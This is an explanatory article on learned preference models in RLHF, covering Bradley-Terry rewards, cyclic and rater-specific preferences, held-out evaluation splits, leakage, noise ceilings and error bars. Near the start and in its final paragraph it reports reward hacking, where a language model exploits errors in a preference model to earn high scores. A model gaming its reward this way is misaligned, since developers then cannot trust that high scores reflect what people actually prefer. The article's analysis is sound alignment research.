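# Expressiveness and reliability in learned preference models for AI alignment

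## What a preference model represents, and why more expressive ones may fail

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two responses to a prompt people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers fit such a model to recorded human judgements, then use its predictions to train a language model. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the method suits tasks with no correct answer, such as deciding which of two poems is better. It is still in use at the frontier. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs.

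Preference models differ in expressiveness, the range of preference patterns they can represent, and in reliability, how accurate and stable their predictions are on data they were not fitted to. A more expressive model is often no more reliable, because it has more to estimate from the same comparisons.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the basic procedure, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gives one comparison per pair of responses, so a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these comparisons and then trained the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

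The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), dominates current practice. It gives each response one number, its reward r, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

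If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards.

To fit the rewards, developers minimise the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, averaged over all comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The loss is much larger when the model is confident and wrong. If A's reward had exceeded B's by 5, the loss would have been about 5 when the rater picked B.

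In a sports league, where the same formula ranks teams, each team plays many matches. Responses to prompts do not. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast the two situations: a public leaderboard of 130 language models drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons, while in reward modelling each response typically enters just one. Nobody could estimate a separate reward for every response from so little. Developers instead take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The network computes the reward from the text, and can therefore score responses that no one has judged. (Generative reward models, the other mainstream type according to *RRC* (2026), write out a judgement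 in words instead.)

Steering the language model comes next. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, state the objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not remove it. Nearly all the responses that the reward model scores at this stage are new, and training pushes the language model towards whatever gets a high score, errors included.

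### One ranking for all comparisons and all raters

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a single ranking of the responses, by reward, fits all the comparisons, so the higher-ranked response in any pair should win more often. It also assumes that this ranking fits all the raters, since the formula has no term for who is judging.

Sun and colleagues explain that this would mean each response has a fixed utility, each rater perceives that utility with some personal deviation, and the difference between two such deviations follows a logistic distribution. Disagreement between raters would then be only error around a shared standard.

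Few researchers take this literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, presents the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies using a single utility number only under certain conditions, such as transitive preferences, and Lambert argues that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. The fitting procedure still returns a model when the assumptions fail. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that this is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, with the most weight given to the pairs that raters compared most often. Whether it is close enough depends on how the assumptions fail.

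A scalar reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of the three comparisons. To match these preferences, the model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The fit with the lowest log loss gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, so it captures none of the three preferences. Its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a model that can give each pair its own probability.

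Zhang and colleagues illustrate cyclic preferences with someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A person who judges by several criteria at once can have such preferences, and so can a group whose members are each consistent. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that cycles in language models' own choices likewise come from a mix of several orderings. Earlier work had attributed those cycles to noise around one ordering.

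The right remedy for a cycle depends on its source. For the three raters above, a model that scores pairs can reproduce the group's cycle, but it gives every rater the same prediction, 67% for the majority's choice. A separate scalar reward for each rater would predict all nine choices correctly. A cycle in pooled data may therefore be a reason to distinguish the raters, but it is not by itself a reason to stop representing preferences as rankings.

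The second assumption can fail without any cycle. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that cannot distinguish its users can either always give the majority's response, which is wrong for 49% of users every time, or mix the two in proportion, which is wrong for everyone about half the time. A Bradley-Terry model represents a 51 to 49 split as a reward difference of 0.04, so it treats the two responses as practically equal even though every user may clearly prefer one.

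If 51% of pooled judgements favor the first of two responses, a preference model that always predicts the first is right 51% of the time. Knowing who is asking would raise its accuracy to 100% if each person's preference is firm, but would not raise it at all if each person is nearly indifferent and picks the first response 51% of the time. The pooled figure is the same in both cases, and only repeated or related judgements by the same people can distinguish them.

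Real data have the same ambiguity. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That is the rate to expect if every labeler recognises the better response in 84% of cases and makes a mistake in the rest, but also if the labelers make no mistakes and 84% of them have one preference while 16% have the opposite one.

Pooling preferences from groups that really do differ can also leave the smaller group poorly represented. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on something hidden from the model, such as the rater's identity. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average chance of winning (the Borda count of voting theory) rather than by their average benefit to raters. If raters choose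 consistently and split 51 to 49, the majority's response ranks higher even if the majority barely cares and the minority cares a great deal. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) reports that a single reward model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences on a dataset built from a larger and a smaller group of users.

### Two ways to add expressiveness

Each assumption has its own relaxation.

| What changes | Least expressive | In between | Most expressive |
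|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the single ranking | Scalar: one reward per response | A scalar reward plus a cyclic component | Pairwise: a score for each pair of responses |
| Distinguishing raters | Pooled: one model for everybody | Partly shared: common features, weighted differently for each rater | A separate model for each rater |

A model that scores pairs of responses is called a general preference model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes an intermediate hybrid with separate scalar and cyclic parts. In the second row, the intermediate case is the model from Barreto and colleagues, which learns a set of response features from all raters together and then a short list of weights for each person. They warn that with too many features, the model may in effect become a separate reward model for each rater.

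The two rows are independent of each other. A single pooled model can contain many cycles even when each rater's own ranking has none.

More expressive preference models have more quantities to estimate. For ten responses to one prompt, a scalar model needs nine numbers, since only differences matter, while a pairwise model needs 45. With 100 raters, a separate scalar model for each rater brings the total to 900. A partly shared model with three features needs about 330, because it has three feature values for each response and three weights for each rater. A separate pairwise model for each rater needs 4,500. A neural network computes these numbers from text, so it does not have to learn them one at a time, but the counts show how much more has to be estimated from the same comparisons.

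### Why a better fit to the training data proves nothing

A model underfits when it is too rigid to represent a real pattern, as the scalar model was with the cycle. It overfits when it reproduces accidents of the sample. Statisticians call the corresponding errors bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains when predictions are averaged over many samples, and variance is how much the fitted model changes from one sample to the next. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so reducing one term can increase the total if it raises the other by more.

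Suppose raters prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time on average, but one particular rater does so 70% of the time. A pooled estimate from 500 raters, with one comparison each, will land within a few points of 60%. That is about 10 points off for this rater, and more data from other people won't fix it. An estimate from the rater's own comparisons has no such bias, but with five comparisons its typical error is about 20 points. The pooled estimate is therefore more accurate for this rater until they have made about 20 comparisons.

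Dropping the single ranking carries the same risk. Suppose three responses are equally good, raters choose between them by coin toss, and we record one comparison for each pair. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A pairwise model can fit all three comparisons perfectly in every case, while a scalar model must get one wrong whenever there is a cycle. The pairwise model therefore fits the recorded comparisons better on average, but both models are right only half the time on the next comparison. If the pairwise model also assigns high probabilities to the preferences in a cycle, its log loss on new comparisons will be far worse than that of a model that always predicts 50%.

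A general preference model contains the scalar model as a special case, and a rater-specific model contains the pooled one, since every rater can be given the same weights. The larger model's best fit to the training data is therefore never worse than the smaller model's, even if there are no cycles in the preferences and no differences between raters.

Even scalar, pooled reward models overfit, because the network that produces the score is very flexible. When the InstructGPT developers shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfit after one pass over the data. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together markedly improved accuracy and log loss on validation data. According to Lambert, training for a single pass is still the most common practice.

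Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how well performance on trained pairs carries over to held-out pairs. They trained the same scalar model on 25 subsets of each of two human preference datasets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. The model did well on most pairs whether or not it had trained on them. It did better on trained pairs where the rater had a stronger preference, but preference strength made little difference on held-out pairs. The model had also memorised features of how researchers built the datasets, namely which language model wrote a response in one and which recruitment wave a rater came from in the other. The estimates for individual pairs are rough because each pair was held out only five times.

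Rater-specific models can also easily learn individual raters' inconsistencies as if they were values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was skewed in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Sometimes the data may contain no extra structure for a richer model to learn. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, is probably an example. It compares the rate of majority cycles on nine criteria with the 21.1% expected from purely random rankings. Rival factions should raise the rate above that figure, while a weak shared ranking should lower it. All nine rates were at or below 21.1%, four of them significantly below. This suggests that a pooled model should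 do better on these data than a mixture of several rankings, though a cycle count is only indirect evidence.

A direct test compares how well models trained on the same amount of data predict comparisons they have not seen. The results need to be broken down by rater, because a model may predict well for the raters who supplied its data but badly for new raters, or well on average but badly for a minority.

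## How held-out preference data measure the trade-off

Researchers set aside part of their preference data before training and test the model on it afterwards. What the test measures depends on which comparisons they set aside, because the model may or may not have trained on other responses to the same prompt or other judgements by the same rater. A rater-specific model can beat a pooled model easily on one split and do no better on another.

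### Four splits

| Test set | Raters in training data? | Prompts in training data? | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | Yes | Yes | The model can fill gaps in what it knows about these people and prompts |
| New prompts | Yes | No | It has learned tastes that carry over to other subjects |
| New raters | No | Yes | It can predict strangers' judgements of familiar material |
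| New raters with new prompts | No | No | It can predict strangers' judgements of unfamiliar material |

Tests on familiar raters measure seen-rater generalisation, and tests on unfamiliar ones measure new-rater generalisation. Barreto and colleagues call these intra-user and inter-user generalisation.

Predicting new comparisons is usually the easiest test. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) uses such a test, holding out 5% of all judgements while keeping at least one judgement of every text and at least one by every annotator in the training data. According to the paper, the number of test judgements an annotator has then depends on how many they have in the training set. If prolific annotators dominate both sets, the average score mostly reflects how well the model predicts the annotators with the most training data.

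This split also matters when deciding whether to drop the single ranking. Suppose the training data contain a rater's choices of A over B and B over C, and the test pair is A and C. A scalar model that has fitted the training pairs must predict A, while a general preference model can predict either. The scalar model is therefore wrong only if the rater prefers C to A, so that the three preferences form a cycle. When the test prompts are new, the training data contain no choices between their responses, so a general preference model has to recognise a cycle from the text alone.

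Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran both a new-prompt test and a new-rater test. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who scored texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. When the texts were new but the raters familiar, giving the model each rater's ID number improved its predictions much more than giving it their age, gender, race and education. When the raters were new, models given either kind of information did about as well as one given only the text. The new ID numbers could not have helped, because the model had not seen them in training, but demographic information might have. The raters scored single texts instead of comparing responses, so the size of the effect may differ for preference models.

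Some datasets cannot support all four splits. In PRISM, about 1,500 people judged chatbot responses in conversations they started themselves. A new rater therefore brings new prompts, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. To get overlapping prompts, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used language models as raters and generated 50 judgements per prompt. This allows the effects of new raters and new prompts to be separated, but only for simulated raters.

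### How test answers leak into training

Leakage occurs when the training data reveal test answers that the model would have to predict in real use. Whether overlap between the training and test data counts as leakage depends on the claim. Including raters from the training data in the test set is fine if the claim is about those raters, but not if it is about the public.

The standard advice for supporting claims about new people is to split the data by person. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) re-split language-understanding datasets so that no annotator had written examples in both the training and test sets. *DQI* (2020), a work on data quality, summarises the finding that models failed to generalise to annotators absent from the training set, and recommends keeping training and test annotators separate. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators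 of Social Norms* (2025) follows this rule but lets the same post appear in both sets, so it tests generalisation to new raters but not to new prompts.

Demographic attributes can identify individual raters even after ID numbers are removed. In the new-prompt test, Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic information mainly improved predictions for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. For those raters the attributes worked as an ID, and the model had learned little about how traits such as age relate to judgement. Someone who saw only that test's results might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned about demographic groups.

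Test answers can also leak when comparisons from the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. If one goes into the test set and the other 35 into training, the training comparisons imply the missing answer in 28 of the 36 cases, because a third response ranks between the two. Any split meant to test new prompts should therefore keep all comparisons from one prompt on the same side.

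Test data can leak into a model more subtly, through decisions researchers make while building it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this. In the study, 87 participants compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal details, and a language model derived scoring criteria from their choices. The researchers split the participants into five groups and tested on each in turn, using only the other four to derive the criteria and choose the tuning settings. If they had derived the criteria once from all the participants, the test participants' choices would have shaped the model.

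Rater-specific models require another data split, because they have no information about a new rater until that person supplies some adaptation examples. Researchers must keep these examples separate from the same person's test comparisons. *LoRe* (2025) uses four sets: training and test data from familiar raters, and adaptation and test data from new raters. In one of its experiments, each familiar simulated rater supplied 45 training examples and each new one supplied nine adaptation examples. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also uses a separate adaptation set, with 50 pairs per new rater in its data on summaries of Reddit posts.

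The score should be reported with the number of adaptation examples, because predicting a new person's preferences is much easier with 300 of their comparisons than with nine. The amount of data per person can also differ by chance between the training, validation and test sets, particularly when there are few raters. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) guards against this by balancing the three sets on how many pairs each person gave.

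### What the scores miss

Pair accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model ranks the preferred response higher. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence. Suppose two models each rank 70% of pairs correctly. One always gives the response it ranks higher a 70% chance of winning, and its log loss is 0.61. The other always gives it a 99% chance, and its log loss is 1.39, twice that of a model that predicts 50% every time.

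Log loss rewards both a correct ranking and appropriate confidence, so on its own it does not show which of them a model lacks. Calibration measures only whether the confidence is appropriate. A model is well calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives a response a 70% chance, raters choose that response about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful, because if researchers randomise the order of the two responses, a model that assigns 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated.

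All of these scores are averages, and they can depend on whether the average is over pairs or over people. Suppose one rater supplies 100 test pairs and ten others supply ten each. If the model is right on half of the first rater's pairs and 80% of each other rater's, its accuracy is 65% averaged over pairs but 77% averaged over people. A developer who wants to know how well the model would predict a typical user's preferences needs the average over people.

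Averages over people can still hide someone the model serves badly. Reporting accuracy for the worst-served rater is unreliable when each person has few test pairs, because the lowest score is then mostly luck. If a model were right 64% of the time for each of 278 raters, and each supplied 19 test pairs, the lowest observed accuracy would typically be about 32%. A better method is to identify the worst-served raters using half of each rater's test pairs, then score them on the other half. Another option is to choose the group without looking at the model's errors. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines minority users as those who agree with the majority vote less than half the time, and reports accuracy for individual users.

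No statistical method fully makes up for scarce data. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate of any test of whether personalisation helps every group by at least some minimum amount. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2^k groups, so each extra attribute halves the average group size. When the bound is high, no test can reliably determine from the data whether personalisation has left some group no better off.

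Held-out data can also test whether a model's predictions stay the same when a request is reworded. *RMGAP*, a benchmark for reward models (Zhou and Li, 2026), gives a model three phrasings of the same request and four candidate responses, and counts it as consistent only if it ranks the responses in the same order each time. This measures only stability, since a model that ranked responses by length would be perfectly consistent. Zhou and Li therefore also report pair accuracy and a stricter measure, best-of-N accuracy, which requires the model to rank the right response above all three alternatives.

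### Gains that pair accuracy cannot detect

Some differences between raters have no effect on pair accuracy at all. Suppose a pooled model gives each response a reward r, and a rater-specific model converts this to a personal score with a straight line:

s = a × r + b, with a > 0

For any two responses A and B,

s(A) − s(B) = a × (r(A) − r(B))

The offset b cancels, and because a is positive, the difference keeps its sign. The rater-specific model therefore ranks every pair the same way as the pooled model and has the same pair accuracy. This holds for any test set and any number of raters, even if a and b differ between raters. If a were negative for a rater, every prediction for that rater would flip.

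The slope a changes the predicted probabilities. For a reward difference of 1, a slope of 2 raises the predicted chance that the rater prefers the better response from 73% to 88%, which suits a decisive rater, and a slope of 0.5 lowers it to 62%, which suits an erratic one. Log loss falls when these probabilities fit the rater better. In *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), which fits such lines to PRISM raters, log loss fell by 5.7% while pair accuracy stayed at 68.34%. The offset affects neither score, but it helps predict ratings on a numerical scale, where some people are more generous than others.

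A rater-specific model can therefore learn something about its raters without improving pair accuracy, but it is then no better at choosing between responses. The slope could still matter in training, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. To improve pair accuracy, the model has to change the order of some responses for some raters, for example by giving more weight to one person's dislike of long answers.

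### The noise ceiling

People contradict themselves, so even a perfect model of their preferences would mispredict some of their choices. Researchers can estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, by showing raters the same pair twice.

Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair and reports it with probability q, where q is at least one half. Otherwise the rater reports the opposite. Suppose also that the noise is symmetric (equally likely whichever response the rater really prefers) and independent from one occasion to the next. A model that knew every settled preference would then predict the recorded choices with accuracy q, and no model could do better. The rater repeats a choice if both reports are right or both are wrong, so the probability of a repeat is

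c = q² + (1 − q)²

This rearranges to 2q² − 2q + 1 − c = 0. The solution that is at least one half is

q = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

If a rater repeats 82% of their choices, the accuracy ceiling is (1 + √(2 × 0.82 − 1))/2, or 90%. The ceiling falls to 50% for a rater who repeats only half of them, which is the rate expected from choosing at random.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes monitoring annotators by giving them duplicate items, models a person who judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful judgements always come out the same way, the square root, √(2c − 1), is the share of pairs that the person judges carefully. At c = 0.82, that share is 80%.

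The formula treats all pairs as equally noisy, so it overestimates the ceiling when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose a rater always repeats the same choice on half the pairs and tosses a coin on the other half. The overall repeat rate is 75%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 85%, but the true ceiling is 75%. In general, the ceiling lies between the repeat rate c and the formula's value.

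Few studies have measured c directly for chatbot responses, and those are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response in 68% of cases, which puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where their preference had been slight. These figures are rough, because even if all 75 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79% for the overall repeat rate and from 69% to 88% for the formula's ceiling.

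Accuracies from different papers may also not be comparable, because some papers leave out slight preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on strong preferences, and *SynthesizeMe!* dropped PRISM pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%. Filters like these probably raise the highest accuracy a model can reach, so a model can score higher without being better.

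Ghafouri and colleagues found more evidence of inconsistency in PRISM, where participants also scored responses from 0 to 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Wording also affects ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. These figures can't be converted directly into a repeat rate for choices, since a rater can change a score by 15 points and still prefer the same response.

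Raters' inconsistency is also skewed, which casts doubt on the assumption that noise is symmetric. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, a gap that symmetric errors would not produce. Systematic errors can also raise the repeat rate. A rater who favours the response on the left will repeat that choice if the order stays the same, and a model that is given the order can learn to predict it. The ceiling then describes how predictable the rater's clicks are rather than how well a model could learn what the rater values.

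The idea is older than language models. Researchers on recommender systems ask users to rate items again to estimate a "magic barrier", a limit on accuracy beyond which they regard improvements as pointless. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) treats this limit as uncertain because it is estimated from a finite number of repeated ratings.

### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's performance and individual raters' consistency. They suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, relying on an analogy with reliability scores for survey questions because most preference datasets contain no repeats. If the 0.9 is a repeat rate, it implies a ceiling of up to 95%, whereas a ceiling of 90% needs a repeat rate of only 82% under the formula.

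Differences between people may not explain all of this gap. The same formula gives a pooled model's ceiling if c is the rate at which two different raters agree. For the InstructGPT labelers, who agreed 72.6% of the time, that ceiling would be 84%. If each labeler also repeated only 72.6% of their own choices, the individual ceiling would be 84% too, and personalisation could not raise it. If they repeated 82%, the individual ceiling would be 90%, so personalisation could add up to six points.

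Suppose a pooled model on such data is right 70% of the time. It falls 20 points short of the individual ceiling, but a better pooled model could gain 14 of those points without knowing who was judging. A large gap between a pooled model and the noise ceiling is therefore weak evidence that distinguishing raters would help, unless researchers also know how often different raters agree.

An accuracy ceiling can also expose mistakes. *TASTE* estimates that a single designer sides with the majority of a five-person panel 74.1% of the time on average, and treats any model accuracy above 78% on its data as a probable sign of leakage or faulty labels. The 74.1% partly reflects the fact that each designer's own vote counts toward the majority, since five people voting by coin toss would side with their own majority 69% of the time on average.

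### How precise the scores are

Test comparisons from the same rater are not independent. If a model misunderstands someone's taste, it will get many of that person's choices wrong, so 20 comparisons from one rater carry less information than one each from 20 raters. *GYROval* (2026) cites the survey statistician Kish's correction for this, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

where n is the average number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between a model's successes on two comparisons by the same rater.

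Raj's test on new PRISM raters has 5,402 pairs from 278 people, or about 19.4 pairs per rater, and the model's accuracy is 64%. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.64 × 0.36 / 5,402), or 0.65 points, and the 95% interval would extend 1.3 points either way. With an illustrative within-rater correlation ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.92, and the interval widens by its square root to 1.8 points either way, making the test about as informative as 2,800 independent pairs. That correlation corresponds to the model's true accuracy varying between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

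The correction can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated it for language-model tests with groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. The corrected standard error was three times the naive one on one reading test, but only 10% larger on another. *evalci* (2026), a software library that automates such calculations, notes that most evaluations still report scores without error bars.

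Miller also recommends comparing two models pair by pair, since both tend to get the same pairs wrong. Suppose a new model scores 65% on the same 5,402 pairs and the old one 64%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference is 1 point, plus or minus 1.8. If exactly one of the models is right on 10% of the pairs and they agree on the rest, the paired interval narrows to plus or minus 0.8 points, and the gain looks real. But if the differences have a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the interval widens to plus or minus 1.2 points and includes zero again.

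Resampling by rater is an alternative that needs no formula. Researchers draw 278 times at random from the 278 raters, with replacement, so some raters appear more than once and others not at all. They include all of a rater's comparisons each time that rater is drawn, then recalculate the difference between the models. Raj repeats a procedure like this 4,000 times to get the interval for his main result. Resampling single comparisons instead would ignore the correlation among each rater's judgments and give an interval that is too narrow. If many people judge the same prompts, judgments of the same prompt are also correlated, and the analysis needs to account for both raters and prompts.

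Neither method works well with few raters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the corrected standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer. Dong and colleagues used the five most prolific annotators from a dataset of summaries, and *One Adapts to Any* had 40 people in its version of the data and held out half of them as new raters. Such studies may contain thousands of comparisons, but they provide little evidence about how results would vary across people.

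### A fair comparison

A comparison between a simple model and a more expressive one is informative only if expressiveness is the main difference between them. Both should start from the same base language model and train on the same preference comparisons. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, tests all its methods on the same two base models. Both also need equal tuning effort, because extra attempts at finding good settings can improve results by themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each personalisation method they compared the same number of tuning runs.

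The two kinds of expressiveness need separate tests. If a study replaces a pooled scalar model with a rater-specific pairwise one, its results cannot show which change caused a gain. Training all four combinations (scalar and pairwise, each pooled and rater-specific) would separate the effects. A useful control for the rater-specific models is to retrain them with shuffled rater labels, since any gain that remains did not come from information about the raters.

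Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* averages over three seeds, Shenfeld and colleagues over five in their comparison of methods, and Orlikowski and colleagues over 30. Using more seeds gives a better estimate of how much the results depend on this randomness, but not of how much they depend on which raters happened to be in the test set. Estimating that requires resampling by rater, even when the spread across seeds is small.

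Which model scores better can depend on how much data each rater provides. On PRISM, Raj's separate fits for each rater only caught up with the pooled fit at 20 ratings per person, while fits with shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the population average, overtook it at five. Separate fits would therefore have looked worse than the pooled fit in a study with ten ratings per person but better in one with 50. Learning curves, which plot the score against the amount of data, show where one model overtakes another.

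Rater-specific models need two such curves, one for comparisons per rater and one for the number of raters, because 10,000 comparisons could come from 100 people or from 5,000. More comparisons per rater make it easier to estimate what is particular to that person, while more raters make it easier to learn which differences recur across the population. Dong and colleagues vary the number of adaptation examples from 30 to 300. Barreto and colleagues vary both that number and the number of raters in training, and test on 500 simulated raters excluded from training.

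## Theory: the cost of allowing cyclic preferences

A preference model that learned each pair of responses separately could represent any cycle, but it would need far more data than a scalar model, because judgements of A against B and of B against C would not help it predict A against C. The amount of extra data needed without a single ranking therefore depends on how much the model can still infer about one pair from judgements of others.

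### How a general preference model represents a cycle

The general preference model that Zhang and colleagues propose gives each response a short list of numbers, called an embedding, in place of a single reward. A language model reads the prompt and the response, and a small added layer turns its final internal state into the embedding. In the simplest version the embedding has two numbers. If A's embedding is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), the score for A over B is

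s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The logistic function then turns the score into a probability, and training minimises the log loss, both as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The predicted probabilities of "A over B" and "B over A" therefore add up to 100%, and a response compared with itself gets 50%. Pairwise models that read both responses in one text don't guarantee this, and their predictions can change with the order of the responses. They also run the network once for every pair, which is 45 times for ten responses, while the embedding model runs it once for every response, or ten times.

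Drawing the embeddings as arrows from a common point shows how a cycle can arise. When all arrows have length 1, the score for A over B is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A's arrow to B's. If A points to 0°, B to 120° and C to 240°, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are all 120°. All three scores equal sin 120°, or 0.87, so the model predicts each preference in the cycle with a probability of 70%. Multiplying the scores by 2.5 raises this to 90%. With scalar rewards, the three probabilities cannot all exceed 50%.

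The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is always 1. With embeddings (r(A), 1) and (r(B), 1), the formula gives

s(A, B) = r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B) = r(A) − r(B)

With longer embeddings, the model adds up several such scores, one for each successive pair of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that embeddings of 2K numbers can reproduce any table of scores among K responses. The models they trained used embeddings of two to eight numbers. For ten responses, a scalar model has 9 degrees of freedom, a two-number embedding has 17, an eight-number embedding has 44, and an unrestricted table has 45. An eight-number embedding therefore hardly restricts the preferences among ten responses. Any restriction has to come from the network, which computes the embeddings from text and so tends to give similar responses similar embeddings.

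Zhang and colleagues add two components that complicate the link to Bradley-Terry. One is a gate that depends only on the prompt and sets a weight for each pair of numbers in the embedding. The other rescales every embedding to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded. Embeddings of the form (r, 1) have different lengths, so the model can't use them directly. If the embedding has four or more numbers and the rewards are bounded, the model can still reproduce Bradley-Terry. It shrinks every (r, 1) by the same factor until none is longer than 1, then uses the second pair of numbers to bring the total length up to 1. The gate gives the second pair a weight of zero and the first pair a large weight. With only two numbers, the model can still approximate Bradley-Terry by keeping all the embeddings within a narrow arc, where the sine of the angle between two embeddings is nearly proportional to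 the angle.

### What it costs to learn every pair separately

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work through an example in which a single ranking really does fit, so the ability to represent cycles brings no benefit. A prompt has K responses, and raters label each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs n times. The true probability that a rater prefers A to B is

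1/2 + r(A) − r(B)

which is a straight-line version of Bradley-Terry. The rewards lie between −1/4 and 1/4 and add up to zero.

The first estimator treats each pair separately and predicts the share of its n labels that favoured A. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no results is likely to stray from its expected value. For one pair, the chance of an error of α or more is at most 2e^(−2nα²), and the chance that any of the M pairs has such an error is at most M times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for α shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no error exceeds

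√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

The second estimator assumes that rewards exist. It estimates A's reward by taking the share of labels that favoured A over each other response, subtracting 1/2 from each share, adding up the results and dividing by K. Its prediction for a pair is 1/2 plus the difference between the two estimated rewards. Each reward now draws on n(K − 1) labels instead of n, and the same argument gives a bound of

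√( 2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

With ten responses, 20 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds are 0.43 for separate estimates and 0.23 for pooled ones. With 100 responses, they are 0.55 and 0.09. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the ratio of the separate bound to the pooled one grows as √K, where K is the number of responses.

Formenti and colleagues bound the largest error instead of the average one because a language model trained against a preference model tends to learn to produce responses that the preference model overrates. They conclude that general preference models can be more prone to reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting such errors.

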